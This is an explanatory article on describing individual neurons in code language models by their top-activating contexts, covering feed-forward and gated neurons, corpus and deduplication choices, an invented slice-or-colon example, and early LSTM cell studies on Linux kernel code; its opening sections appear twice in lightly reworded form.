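# Characterising individual neurons in code language models by their top-activating contexts

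## Neurons in a code model and how their top-activating contexts are found

A code language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of source code to predict one piece of a program from the rest. Completion tools such as GitHub Copilot run on such models. Measuring the accuracy of the predictions does not show how the network makes them. A simple way to investigate this is to pick a single neuron, one of the many small units whose outputs the network combines into a prediction, and search a body of code for the passages on which that neuron's output is largest. These passages are the neuron's top-activating contexts. If most of them share an operation, such as slicing an array or opening a network connection, a researcher can use that operation to describe what the neuron responds to.

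The search requires only a corpus (a body of code to search) and enough computing time to run it through the network once. It needs no labelled data or changes to the model. Its results are easy to over-interpret and depend a good deal on the researcher's choices.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A tokenizer first cuts the code into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. `return` is usually a single token, a long variable name may take four or five, and many tokenizers join punctuation that often occurs together, such as `):`, into one. Most code models learn to predict the next token. Given `for i in`, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, call next-token models the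 predominant kind of code model and study two examples, CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder. Masked models such as CodeBERT instead predict a hidden token from the code on both sides of it. In a next-token model, everything the network computes at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later code cannot have caused a neuron's activation to peak at that token.

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. At every token the network keeps a vector *x*, a list of *d* numbers, and each layer updates it in two stages. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward layer processes the vector at each token separately. Both stages add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts it into probabilities for the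 next token.

The neurons sit in the feed-forward layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote that layer, leaving out small constant terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V.$$

*K* and *V* are tables of weights, each with *d*ₘ rows of *d* numbers, and *f* is a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Call the *i*-th row of *K* *kᵢ* and the *i*-th row of *V* *vᵢ*. The product *xK*ᵀ is then a list of *d*ₘ numbers, and the *i*-th of them is the dot product *x·kᵢ*, which is large when *x* points in much the same direction as *kᵢ*. The function *f* acts on each number in the list separately. Multiplying the result by *V* scales every row of *V* by the matching number and adds the rows up:

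$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

Each term of this sum is one neuron. At each token, neuron *i* has a single number as its activation, *f(x·kᵢ)*, and adds *vᵢ* multiplied by that number to the residual stream. The input weights *kᵢ* determine what the neuron responds to, and the output weights *vᵢ* determine what it contributes. Geva and colleagues call *kᵢ* the "key" and *vᵢ* the "value". They found that people could recognise patterns in the inputs that activate a key most strongly, which is the main reason to look for such patterns in code.

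CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder each have 32 layers with *d* = 2,560 and 4*d* = 10,240 neurons per layer, for a total of 327,680 neurons per model. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

An activation has no absolute scale. Multiplying *kᵢ* by ten and dividing *vᵢ* by ten leaves a ReLU layer's output unchanged but makes the neuron's activations ten times as large. A value of 9 is therefore high or low only relative to the same neuron's other activations. This makes raw activations suitable for ranking contexts within one neuron, but mostly not for ranking neurons against each other.

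### Gated layers and negative activations

Many newer models use a feed-forward layer with an extra set of input weights. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these layers cheaper to run, names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

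Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers to nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) says that the gate vector controls whether the neuron fires and the other input vector determines the sign of its activation.

A ReLU neuron either adds its output vector or contributes nothing, but a gated neuron can also subtract its output vector when its activation is negative. A strongly negative activation can affect the prediction as much as a strongly positive one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open text model, that promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative and suppresses it if its activation is positive. The activation is strongly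 negative at the end of the fragment "puts you on multiple webpages at", where an expression of time would fit. Someone who read only the highest activations would miss the contexts in which the neuron promotes "when".

Gerstner and Schütze also point out a symmetry in gated neurons. Reversing the signs of both *w*ᵢₙ and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged but flips the sign of every activation, so the highest and lowest contexts trade places. Which end counts as "top" is therefore an accident of training, which makes the usual habit of reading only that end rather arbitrary. It makes sense to rank both ends, and Avrahamy and colleagues accordingly write two descriptions per neuron, one for each sign. The second list is not always worth the effort. For many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, one side reached far larger values than the other,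 and the larger side was often easier to interpret.

Swish also dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, to a minimum of about −0.28, so a weakly closed gate can still pass a small value with its sign reversed. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that reinforces the word "again" in this way. Contexts where this happens fall in the middle of the ranking, so examining only the top and bottom will miss them.

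### From a corpus to a description

Let *aᵢ(t)* be the activation of neuron *i* at token *t*. The score of a context *c* is usually its peak,

$$A_i(c) = \max_{t \in c} a_i(t),$$

and the top-activating contexts are the *k* contexts in the corpus with the highest scores.

The first step is to choose a corpus to search for top-activating contexts. Geva and colleagues searched their model's own training text, assuming that a neuron's patterns were learned from it. Gerstner and Schütze took 20 million tokens from OLMo's training data. Haider and colleagues collected fresh files from GitHub, 5,000 each for Python, Java and Go, from repositories with at least 50 stars. Fresh code of the same general type is a reasonable substitute for training data, though a pattern that was common in training may be rare in the new files.

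The next step is to run the corpus through the model and record the activations. A million tokens of code produce about 330 billion activations in CodeGen-Mono, which are impractical to store in full. A program can instead keep a running list of each neuron's top-activating contexts, ideally with a random sample of the others, because the top contexts do not show how the neuron behaves at lower activations.

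A neuron has an activation at each token, so ranking contexts requires a single score for each one. Haider and colleagues take the maximum over the tokens. Geva and colleagues treat every prefix of a sentence as a separate context and score it at its last token, so "I love dogs" yields three scores. Averaging over the tokens is also possible, but a neuron that fires on only one colon in a 200-token function would then score close to zero. Taking the maximum favours long contexts, which have more chances of containing a high value. Using windows of equal length removes most of this bias.

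The number of contexts to keep depends largely on who will read them. Geva and colleagues gave human annotators the top 25 prefixes, and Haider and colleagues kept the top 50. Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, left the comparison to a program, so they could keep the top 1 per cent of a set of product reviews, or 435 reviews per neuron. When the reader is a language model, longer lists seem to help little. *Circuit Insights* (2025), a paper on describing model components from their weights, cites earlier work in which using more than 5 to 10 top examples hardly improved the descriptions. One of the methods it uses for comparison stores the top 1,000 activations and samples 15 of them evenly, which guards a little against a run of near-identical examples at the very top.

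The researcher has to remove duplicates before cutting the list to its final length. If 40 of the 50 contexts are copies of one passage, the researcher has only eleven distinct observations.

The display should show the peak token and enough of the surrounding code to make sense of it. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes descriptions of neurons, uses a window of 24 tokens around the peak in one of its methods. Another common format prints each token beside its activation, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. Most of the tokens shown will have nothing to do with the neuron. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) identifies which earlier tokens the activation depends on and marks the rest to be ignored. This is well worth doing for code, because a 24-token window will contain variable names, brackets and operators whatever the neuron responds to.

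A person or a program then writes a description of the neuron from these contexts. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to name every pattern that occurred in at least 3 of the 25 prefixes, a minimum chosen because three occurrences would be unlikely by chance, and to mark which prefixes contained it. Mondal and colleagues began with a fixed set of labels and gave a neuron every label whose share among its top reviews passed a threshold. Many recent projects show the contexts to a large language model and ask what they have in common. Each method produces a hypothesis based on the most favourable contexts in the corpus, so it needs to be tested on contexts that weren't used to write it.

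### What source code changes

Because programmers copy text and code, thousands of files open with the same licence notice, and projects contain whole libraries from other projects. In a next-token model, a notice at the start of a file produces identical activations each time, since the tokens before the peak are identical. If a neuron peaks within the notice, its entire list of top-activating contexts will be copies of one sentence. Removing exact copies of files does not help much, because the files differ further down. Comparing only the window around each peak, after removing years and names, works better. But this can discard independent evidence, such as slice expressions that three programmers wrote separately and that differ only in the name of the array.

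Capping the number of contexts from any one repository is a simple compromise. Haider and colleagues collected Python files from 50 repositories, with an average of a hundred files each, so one project's coding habits could easily account for much of a neuron's top 50 contexts. A licence neuron can still be interesting. The researcher should note how many copies the filter removed and then examine the remaining contexts.

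Indentation also makes top-activating contexts harder to interpret. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block the line belongs to. Some tokenizers use one token per space, while others use a single token for a run of eight. A peak on such a token is invisible unless the display marks it, and any cleaning step that collapses white space destroys the pattern the neuron may respond to. The order of the tokens matters too. Suppose that all the top contexts show an indented `return`, with the peak on the spaces. The model computed that activation before it reached `return`, so "return statements" would be an inaccurate description. The neuron can at most respond to code after which a `return` is likely.

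Mixing programming languages in one corpus skews the list of top contexts towards whichever language has the most code. If nine tenths of the loops are Python and one tenth Java, a neuron that responds equally to both will show about 45 Python loops among its top 50 and will look like a Python neuron. Single characters are also misleading because their roles differ between languages: a colon opens a block in Python, forms part of the assignment sign `:=` in Go, and separates the variable from the collection in one type of Java loop. Haider and colleagues avoid the skew by presenting their contexts language by language. However, every language then gets a full list, even if the neuron barely fires in it, so readers need to compare activation values across the lists. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) addresses language specificity more directly by measuring how evenly a neuron's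 activations spread over several languages.

Code is much easier to work with than prose in one respect, because a parser, the program that turns source text into a tree of statements and expressions, can determine the grammatical role of every colon in a valid file. No such program exists for the topics of product reviews, so Mondal and colleagues had to ask a language model whether each label applied to each review. With a parser, a researcher can label millions of tokens exactly and count how often the neuron fires on each type, instead of judging fifty contexts by eye. The researcher has to parse the whole file before cutting it into windows, because a fragment such as `priors[:, 2:])` is not valid Python by itself. The researcher also has to choose a label for tokens like `):` that cover two grammatical elements.

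Haider and colleagues used regular expressions, which are patterns for text search, to pick out neurons whose top contexts mention a given library. This is quicker than parsing and works on code fragments, but it is less exact. A search for `np.` will count a comment that only mentions the library, and unless the pattern marks the dot as literal, it will also match the middle of the word `input`. Both tools reveal little about what the code means. For example, a parser can detect that a line contains a slice, but it can't determine whether the line is about images.

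### An invented neuron: array slice or colon?

The neuron, contexts and activations in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher has run eight short pieces of Python through a model and recorded the neuron's peak activation in each. The peak falls on the colon in every piece that has one.

| Context | What it contains | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| `rows[1:4]` | array slice | 9.1 |
| `batch[:, 0]` | array slice | 8.7 |
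| `x[:-3]` | array slice | 8.2 |
| `width: int = 80` | type annotation | 4.0 |
| `{"width": 80}` | dictionary entry | 3.8 |
| `if done:` | if-line | 3.5 |
| `total = total + 1` | no colon | 0.1 |
| `return name` | no colon | 0.0 |

With *k* = 3, the researcher sees three array slices and writes "array slice", but "colon" fits equally well because all three contain one. People will tend to prefer "array slice" because, I suspect, no one's first guess is a punctuation mark, and that preference is not evidence about what the neuron responds to.

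## Neurons in a code model and how their top-activating contexts are found

A code language model is a neural network trained on a large body of source code to predict one piece of a program from the rest. Completion tools such as GitHub Copilot use these models. Measuring how often the predictions are right doesn't show how the network makes them. A simple way to look inside is to pick a single neuron, one of the many small units whose outputs the network combines into a prediction, and search a body of code for the passages on which that neuron's output is largest. These are the neuron's top-activating contexts. If most of them slice an array, for example, or open a network connection, a researcher can describe the neuron as responding to that operation.

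The search requires only a corpus (the body of code to search) and enough computing time to run it through the network once. It needs no labelled data or changes to the model. Its results are easy to over-interpret, and they depend a good deal on the researcher's choices.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A tokenizer first cuts the code into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. `return` is usually a single token, a long variable name may take four or five, and many tokenizers join punctuation that often occurs together, such as `):`, into one token. Most code models are trained to predict the next token. Given `for i in`, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, call this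 the predominant kind of code model and study two examples, CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder. Masked models such as CodeBERT instead predict a hidden token from the code on both sides of it. In a next-token model, everything the network computes at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so code to the right of a neuron's activation peak cannot have caused the peak.

These models are transformers, which are stacks of identically structured layers. At every token the network keeps a vector *x* of *d* numbers, and each layer updates it in two stages. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, then a feed-forward block processes the vector at each token separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and after the last layer the network converts it into probabilities for the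 next token.

The neurons sit in the feed-forward layer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote that layer, leaving out small constant terms, as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^{\top})V.$$

*K* and *V* are tables of weights, each with *d*ₘ rows of *d* numbers, and *f* is a simple function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Call the *i*-th row of *K* *kᵢ* and the *i*-th row of *V* *vᵢ*. The product *xK*ᵀ is then a list of *d*ₘ numbers, and the *i*-th of them is the dot product *x·kᵢ*, which is large when *x* points strongly in the direction of *kᵢ*. The function *f* acts on each number in the list separately. Multiplying the result by *V* scales every row of *V* by the matching number and adds the rows up:

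$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i.$$

Each term of this sum is one neuron. At each token, neuron *i* has a single number as its activation, *f(x·kᵢ)*, and adds *vᵢ* multiplied by that number to the residual stream. The input weights *kᵢ* determine what the neuron responds to, and the output weights *vᵢ* determine what it contributes. Geva and colleagues call *kᵢ* the "key" and *vᵢ* the "value". They found that people could recognise patterns in the inputs that activate a key most strongly, which is the main reason to look for such patterns in code.

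CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder each have 32 layers, with *d* = 2,560 and 4*d* = 10,240 neurons per layer, so each model has 327,680 neurons. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights.

A neuron's activations have no absolute scale. Multiplying *kᵢ* by ten and dividing *vᵢ* by ten leaves a ReLU layer's output unchanged but makes the neuron's activations ten times as large. A value of 9 is therefore high or low only relative to the same neuron's activations in other contexts. It makes sense to use raw activations to rank contexts for one neuron, but mostly not to rank neurons against each other.

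### Gated layers and negative activations

Many newer models use a feed-forward layer with an extra set of input weights. *Prox* (2026), a paper on making these layers cheaper to run, names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

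Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and takes large negative ones almost to zero, so the first factor works as a gate. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, say that the gate vector controls whether the neuron fires and the other input vector determines the sign of its activation.

A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector or add nothing, but a gated neuron with a strongly negative activation subtracts its output vector, which can affect the prediction just as much. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in OLMo-7B, an open text model, that promotes the word "when" only if its activation is negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. The activation is strongly negative at the end of the fragment "puts you on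 multiple webpages at", where an expression of time would fit. Someone who read only the highest activations would see the contexts in which the neuron suppresses "when" and miss the ones in which it promotes it.

Gerstner and Schütze also point out a symmetry in gated neurons. Reversing the signs of both *w*ᵢₙ and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged but flips the sign of its activations, so the highest and lowest contexts trade places. Which end counts as "top" is therefore an accident of training, and it makes sense to rank both. Avrahamy and colleagues accordingly write two descriptions per neuron, one for each sign. The extra list is not always worth the effort, because for many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined, one side reached far larger values than the other and was often easier to interpret.

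Swish also dips slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs, with a minimum of about −0.28, so a weakly closed gate can still pass a small value with its sign reversed. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron that reinforces the word "again" in this way. A list of the most extreme activations can easily miss such values because they are small.

### From a corpus to a description

Let *aᵢ(t)* be the activation of neuron *i* at token *t*. The score of a context *c* is usually its peak,

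$$A_i(c) = \max_{t \in c} a_i(t),$$

and the top-activating contexts are the *k* contexts in the corpus with the highest scores.

The search for top-activating contexts starts with a corpus. Geva and colleagues searched their model's own training text, assuming that any patterns a neuron has learned come from it. Gerstner and Schütze took 20 million tokens from OLMo's training data. Haider and colleagues collected 5,000 files each of Python, Java and Go from GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars. Code of the same general type is a reasonable substitute for the training data, though a pattern that was common in training may be rare in the new files.

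The next step is to run the corpus through the model and record activations. One pass yields the activations of every neuron, which are usually too many to store. A million tokens of code produce about 330 billion activations in CodeGen-Mono. A practical program instead keeps a running list of the top-activating contexts for each neuron. A random sample of the other contexts is also worth keeping, because the top contexts don't show how the neuron behaves at lower activations.

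A neuron has an activation at every token in a context, so ranking contexts requires combining these values into one score. Haider and colleagues take the maximum. Geva and colleagues treat every prefix of a sentence as a separate context, so "I love dogs" yields three scores. Averaging over the tokens would also be possible, but a neuron that fires on one colon in a 200-token function would then appear nearly inactive. Taking the maximum favours long contexts, because they have more tokens that could produce a high value. Using windows of equal length removes most of this bias.

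The number of contexts to keep depends largely on who will read them. Geva and colleagues gave human annotators the top 25 prefixes, and Haider and colleagues kept the top 50. In *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024) used a program to compare the contexts, so they could use the top 1 per cent of a set of product reviews, or 435 reviews per neuron. When the reader is a language model, longer lists seem to help little. *Circuit Insights* (2025), a paper on describing model components without relying on activations alone, cites earlier work in which using more than 5 to 10 top examples hardly improved the descriptions. One of the methods it uses for comparison stores the top 1,000 activations and samples 15 of them uniformly, which slightly reduces the risk that the examples are nearly identical, as those at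 the very top can be.

Researchers have to remove duplicates before cutting the list to its final length. If 40 of the 50 contexts are copies of one passage, the list holds only 11 distinct observations.

The display needs to show the peak token and enough of the surrounding code for the reader to make sense of it. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes neuron descriptions, uses a window of 24 tokens around the peak in one of its methods. Another common format prints each token beside its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Much of the displayed code may have nothing to do with the neuron. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) therefore identifies which earlier tokens the activation depends on and marks the others as tokens to ignore. This is very useful for code, because a window of 24 tokens will contain variable names, brackets and operators that would be there whatever the neuron responded to.

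The final step is to describe what the contexts have in common, which a person or a program can do. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to name every pattern that occurred in at least 3 of the 25 prefixes, because three occurrences would be unlikely by chance, and to mark which prefixes contained it. Mondal and colleagues began with a fixed set of labels and gave a neuron every label whose share among its top reviews passed a threshold. In 2023 Bills and colleagues showed the contexts to GPT-4 and asked it what they had in common, and many later projects do the same. All these methods produce a hypothesis drawn from the most favourable contexts in the corpus, so it needs to be tested on held-out contexts that were not used to write it.

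### What source code changes

Programmers copy the same licence notice into the top of thousands of files, and they copy whole libraries from other projects into their own. When a notice is at the very start of a file, a next-token model produces identical activations on it every time, because the tokens before the peak are identical. If a neuron peaks somewhere in the notice, every entry in its list of top contexts will then show the same sentence. Removing exact copies of files does not help much, because the files differ further down. Comparing only the window around each peak, after removing years and names, works better, but it can discard too much. For example, three array slices that differ only in the array's name look like near-duplicates, but they are three pieces of evidence if three programmers wrote them independently.

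Capping the number of contexts from any one repository is an easy compromise. Haider and colleagues collected Python files from 50 repositories, with an average of a hundred files each, so contexts from a single project could easily take up much of a neuron's top 50. A licence neuron can still be interesting. The researcher should note how many copies the filter removed and then look at what remains.

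In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block the line belongs to. Some tokenizers use one token per space, others a single token for a run of eight. A peak on such a token is invisible unless the display draws it, and any cleaning step that collapses white space destroys a pattern the neuron may respond to. If all the top contexts show an indented `return` with the peak on the spaces, "return statements" would be the wrong description, because the model had not reached `return` when it computed that activation. The neuron can at most respond to code after which a `return` is likely.

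Mixing programming languages in one corpus skews the list of top contexts towards the language with the most code. If nine tenths of the loops are Python and one tenth Java, a neuron that responds equally to both will show about 45 Python loops among its top 50 and will look like a Python neuron. Single characters also mislead because their roles differ between languages. A colon can open a block in Python, forms part of the assignment sign `:=` in Go, and separates the variable from the collection in one type of Java loop. Haider and colleagues avoid the skew by presenting their contexts language by language. Every language then gets a full list, even if the neuron barely fires in it, so readers need to compare activation values across the lists. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) takes a more direct approach by measuring how evenly a neuron's activations spread over several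 languages.

Code is much easier to label than prose because a parser, the program that turns source text into a tree of statements and expressions, can determine the grammatical role of every colon in a valid file. No such program exists for the topics of product reviews, so Mondal and colleagues had to ask a language model whether each label applied to each review. With a parser, a researcher can label millions of tokens exactly and count how often the neuron fires on each type, instead of judging fifty contexts by eye. The researcher has to parse the whole file before cutting it into windows, because a fragment such as `priors[:, 2:])` is not valid Python by itself. When a token such as `):` covers two grammatical elements, the researcher also has to decide which label to give it.

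Haider and colleagues used regular expressions, which are patterns for text search, to find neurons whose top contexts mention a given library. Text search is quicker than parsing and works on code fragments, but it is less exact. A search for `np.` will count a comment that merely mentions the library, and unless the pattern marks the dot as literal, it will also match the middle of the word `input`. Neither method can detect much about meaning; a parser can confirm that a line contains a slice, but not that the line is about images.

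### An invented neuron: array slice or colon?

The neuron, contexts and activations below are invented. Suppose a researcher has run eight short pieces of Python through a model and recorded the neuron's peak activation in each. If a piece contains a colon, the peak falls on it.

| Context | What it contains | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| `rows[1:4]` | array slice | 9.1 |
| `batch[:, 0]` | array slice | 8.7 |
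| `x[:-3]` | array slice | 8.2 |
| `width: int = 80` | type annotation | 4.0 |
| `{"width": 80}` | dictionary entry | 3.8 |
| `if done:` | if-line | 3.5 |
| `total = total + 1` | no colon | 0.1 |
| `return name` | no colon | 0.0 |

Suppose a researcher looks at a neuron's top three contexts (*k* = 3), sees three array slices, and labels the neuron "array slice". All three also contain a colon, so the label "colon" fits equally well. Most people would probably choose "array slice" because it sounds more like something a programmer would care about, but that isn't evidence that the neuron responds to slices rather than colons.

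The lower rows do help. The neuron fires on six of the eight contexts, if firing means an activation above 1. "Array slice" covers three of those six and "colon" covers all six, so "colon" is the better description by coverage. But "colon" does not explain why the activations average 8.7 for the slices and only 3.8 for the other colons. Splitting the six into slices and non-slices accounts for over 98 per cent of the variance in their activations. The accurate description is that the neuron responds to colons, and more than twice as strongly to those inside an array slice.

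Editing the input could show whether the neuron needs the colon. Python also allows `rows[slice(1, 4)]`, which selects the same elements without one. If the activation stays near zero there, the neuron needs the colon. If it rises to 8 or 9, the neuron responds to slicing in a more abstract sense, and the colons appeared in the table only because slices are usually written with them.

Haider and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 11 of CodeGen-Mono as responding to array slicing, based on contexts such as `lrs[:, -5:-4, :, :]`, but concede that "it very well might be just capturing the sign :".

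### Four assumptions

Describing a neuron by its top-activating contexts assumes that the individual neuron is a meaningful unit, that its highest activations are representative of its other activations, that the corpus covers what it responds to, and that its activation affects the model's output.

A single neuron may not mean anything by itself, since the layer passes on only the sum of its neurons' contributions. The best argument that it does is that *f* acts on each neuron separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, a text model in which about 200 neurons were enough to account for nearly all of the preference for a singular or a plural verb. That is a small number for a model of this size, but the task is narrow, and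 the result does not show that each neuron has a single meaning.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. *NeuronScope* (2026), which divides the work of describing neurons among several language-model agents, gives one set of neuron descriptions that includes the `#` that begins a Python comment, the `+` that marks an added line in a record of changes, and unfinished code fragments. A list of top contexts can expose a polysemantic neuron if its patterns produce similarly high activations. If one pattern always produces higher activations than the others, it fills the list, and the neuron seems to respond to that pattern alone.

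The slice-or-colon neuron's highest activations do not represent the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues observed the same problem in text models, where descriptions based on top contexts captured a neuron's peak behaviour well but its moderate activations poorly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites work in which such descriptions were also easy to manipulate. Reading some contexts from the middle of the activation range takes little effort and would reveal many cases where the top contexts are unrepresentative.

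Gaps in the corpus are harder to notice, because the procedure always returns *k* contexts. If a neuron responds mainly to database queries and the corpus contains none, the procedure still returns fifty contexts for it. Activations have no absolute scale, so their values don't show that the neuron would respond more strongly to something outside the corpus. Mondal and colleagues ran their procedure on two separate halves of their reviews and found that the labels overlapped by 95 per cent. This is good evidence that the labels were not due to chance in sampling, but it doesn't show that the pool of reviews was broad enough, because both halves came from the same pool.

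A neuron may fire reliably on a pattern without affecting the prediction, for example because its output vector is tiny or other neurons cancel it. The standard check is ablation, which means switching the neuron off and measuring how the predictions change. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Arora and colleagues mainly use mean ablation, partly because zeros can put the network into a state that it never reaches in normal use. Haider and colleagues set the input weights *kᵢ* to zero, which with ReLU has the same effect as zero ablation because *f*(0) = 0.

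Ablation can show that a neuron affects the model's predictions without showing that its description is right. Switching off the invented neuron might well damage predictions after array slices, whichever description is correct. To tell the descriptions apart, the researcher would also have to measure the damage after type annotations, dictionary entries and if-lines.

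## The first readings: recurrent cells on Linux source code and feed-forward neurons on text (2015–2021)

The best-known early reading of single units on source code predates the transformer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained networks to predict the next character of the Linux kernel's source code. They then printed passages of code with each character coloured by the value of one unit, and found that some units tracked comments, if-conditions or nesting. In December 2020, Geva and colleagues posted a more systematic study of a transformer trained on Wikipedia. Researchers later repeated that study's ranking procedure on code models.

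### Memory cells

The units that Karpathy and colleagues displayed belong to LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks. An LSTM reads one character at a time and carries a set of stored numbers forward from each character to the next. Each stored number is a memory cell, and three gates control it:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\tanh(c_t).$$

Here *cₜ* is the cell's value after character *t*. Each gate lies between 0 and 1. The forget gate *fₜ* sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, the input gate *iₜ* how much of a new value *gₜ* it adds, and the output gate *oₜ* how much of the result it passes to the rest of the network. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network computes the gates and *gₜ* from the current input and the same layer's outputs at the previous character.

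Karpathy and colleagues call it a simple exercise to choose weights by hand so that a cell tracks whether the current character is inside a quoted string. One solution keeps the forget gate *f* near 1 and the input gate *i* near 0 on ordinary characters, which preserves the stored value. At a quotation mark, *f* drops to nearly 0, which erases the old value, and the input gate opens only if the cell's previous output was near 0. On `s = "ab";` the cell stays at 0 until the first quotation mark, jumps to 1, holds that value through `a` and `b`, and falls back to 0 at the second mark. The input gate has to depend on the previous output because C uses the same character to open and close a string.

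It was much less obvious that training would find such weights. Training sent error signals back over at most 100 characters, so it did not directly reward a cell for holding a value longer. Karpathy and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration of such a cell in a network trained on real data.

### What the cells tracked in the kernel

The code corpus was the Linux kernel's source and header files, shuffled and joined into one text of 6.2 million characters. The second corpus was Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters), chosen as the opposite extreme because it is ordinary prose with almost no markup. The networks had one to three layers and roughly 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters, tiny by later standards. They had no tokenizer, so every bracket and space was a separate input, and a reader could see exactly which character changed a cell's value.

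In the best kernel network, one cell switched on inside the conditions of if-statements and another inside comments and quoted strings. A third cell's value varied with how deeply an expression was nested. The best network for the novel had a cell that switched on inside quotations and one that tracked the position in the line. Some cells tracked quotations or comment blocks for far more than 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested, plausibly but without testing it, that these cells first developed on shorter stretches and then generalised to longer ones.

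Most cells did nothing recognisable. Karpathy informally estimated that year that about 5 per cent of the cells had learned something he could interpret, or about 26 cells in a layer of 512. The paper shows examples but does not say how a cell qualified as interpretable, so the 5 per cent is best taken as one researcher's impression. The examples are enough to support the limited claim that interpretable cells exist.

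### Coloured passages and ranked lists

In the coloured passages, every character's colour showed tanh(*c*), from red at −1 to blue at +1, so readers could also see where a cell was inactive and whether it switched at the quotation mark or a few characters later. A list of top-activating contexts leaves out most of this information. A good quotation cell is close to its maximum at every character inside every string, so the ranking of its top contexts would depend on tiny differences and the position of the peak would mean very little.

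Top-activating contexts would describe the line-position cell less well. If its value is highest just after a line break and declines steadily from there, it would peak at the start of a line in all of its top contexts, and a sensible reader would label it "start of line". That label misses the steady decline, which is the useful part because it lets the network track its position in the line. The same reader could see the decline in a single paragraph coloured by the cell's value.

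Colouring can also miss what a cell responds to, because a passage covers only a few hundred characters and may not contain whatever activates the cell. CodeGen-Mono has too many neurons for anyone to inspect coloured passages for each one. Ranking searches the whole corpus and works equally well for any number of neurons. It is probably best to rank first and then colour a few complete files for the neurons that look interesting.

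Coloured text is also persuasive and easy to produce. Browne (2017), in *Redraw of Interpretable, long-range LSTM cells visualisation*, recreated the two Tolstoy panels with a short script that contains no network, and labelled the result as a redraw. For the line-position cell, the script starts each line at 0.7 and subtracts a small random amount at each character. The script works rather well as a description of the cell, but a convincing picture doesn't establish that the description matches the cell's real values on text that wasn't chosen for display. Neither Browne nor Karpathy and colleagues measured that match.

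### Did the network use these cells?

Karpathy and colleagues had good evidence that the network as a whole used long-range structure. They compared it with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from counts of what followed the same preceding characters (up to 20). The recurrent network had the lower average loss on the kernel test set, 0.84 against 0.889, so it gave the correct character about 5 per cent more probability on average. Its advantage was largest on white space and brackets, which structure a C program.

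The clearest result came from closing braces. A `}` in C may come hundreds of characters after its `{`. Karpathy and colleagues grouped the closing braces in the test set by that distance and compared the probability each model gave them. Up to 20 characters, where the opening brace is still within the 20-gram model's context, the LSTM did only slightly better. Beyond that, the 20-gram model's probability stayed roughly flat, while the LSTM's advantage grew until about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. So the LSTM carried information about open braces across distances too long for the 20-gram model, though less reliably as the distance grew.

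The gates gave separate evidence of long memory. Several cells had a forget gate above 0.9 almost all the time, so they kept nearly all of their old value from one character to the next. No cell had a forget gate that stayed near zero, so none worked purely from the current input.

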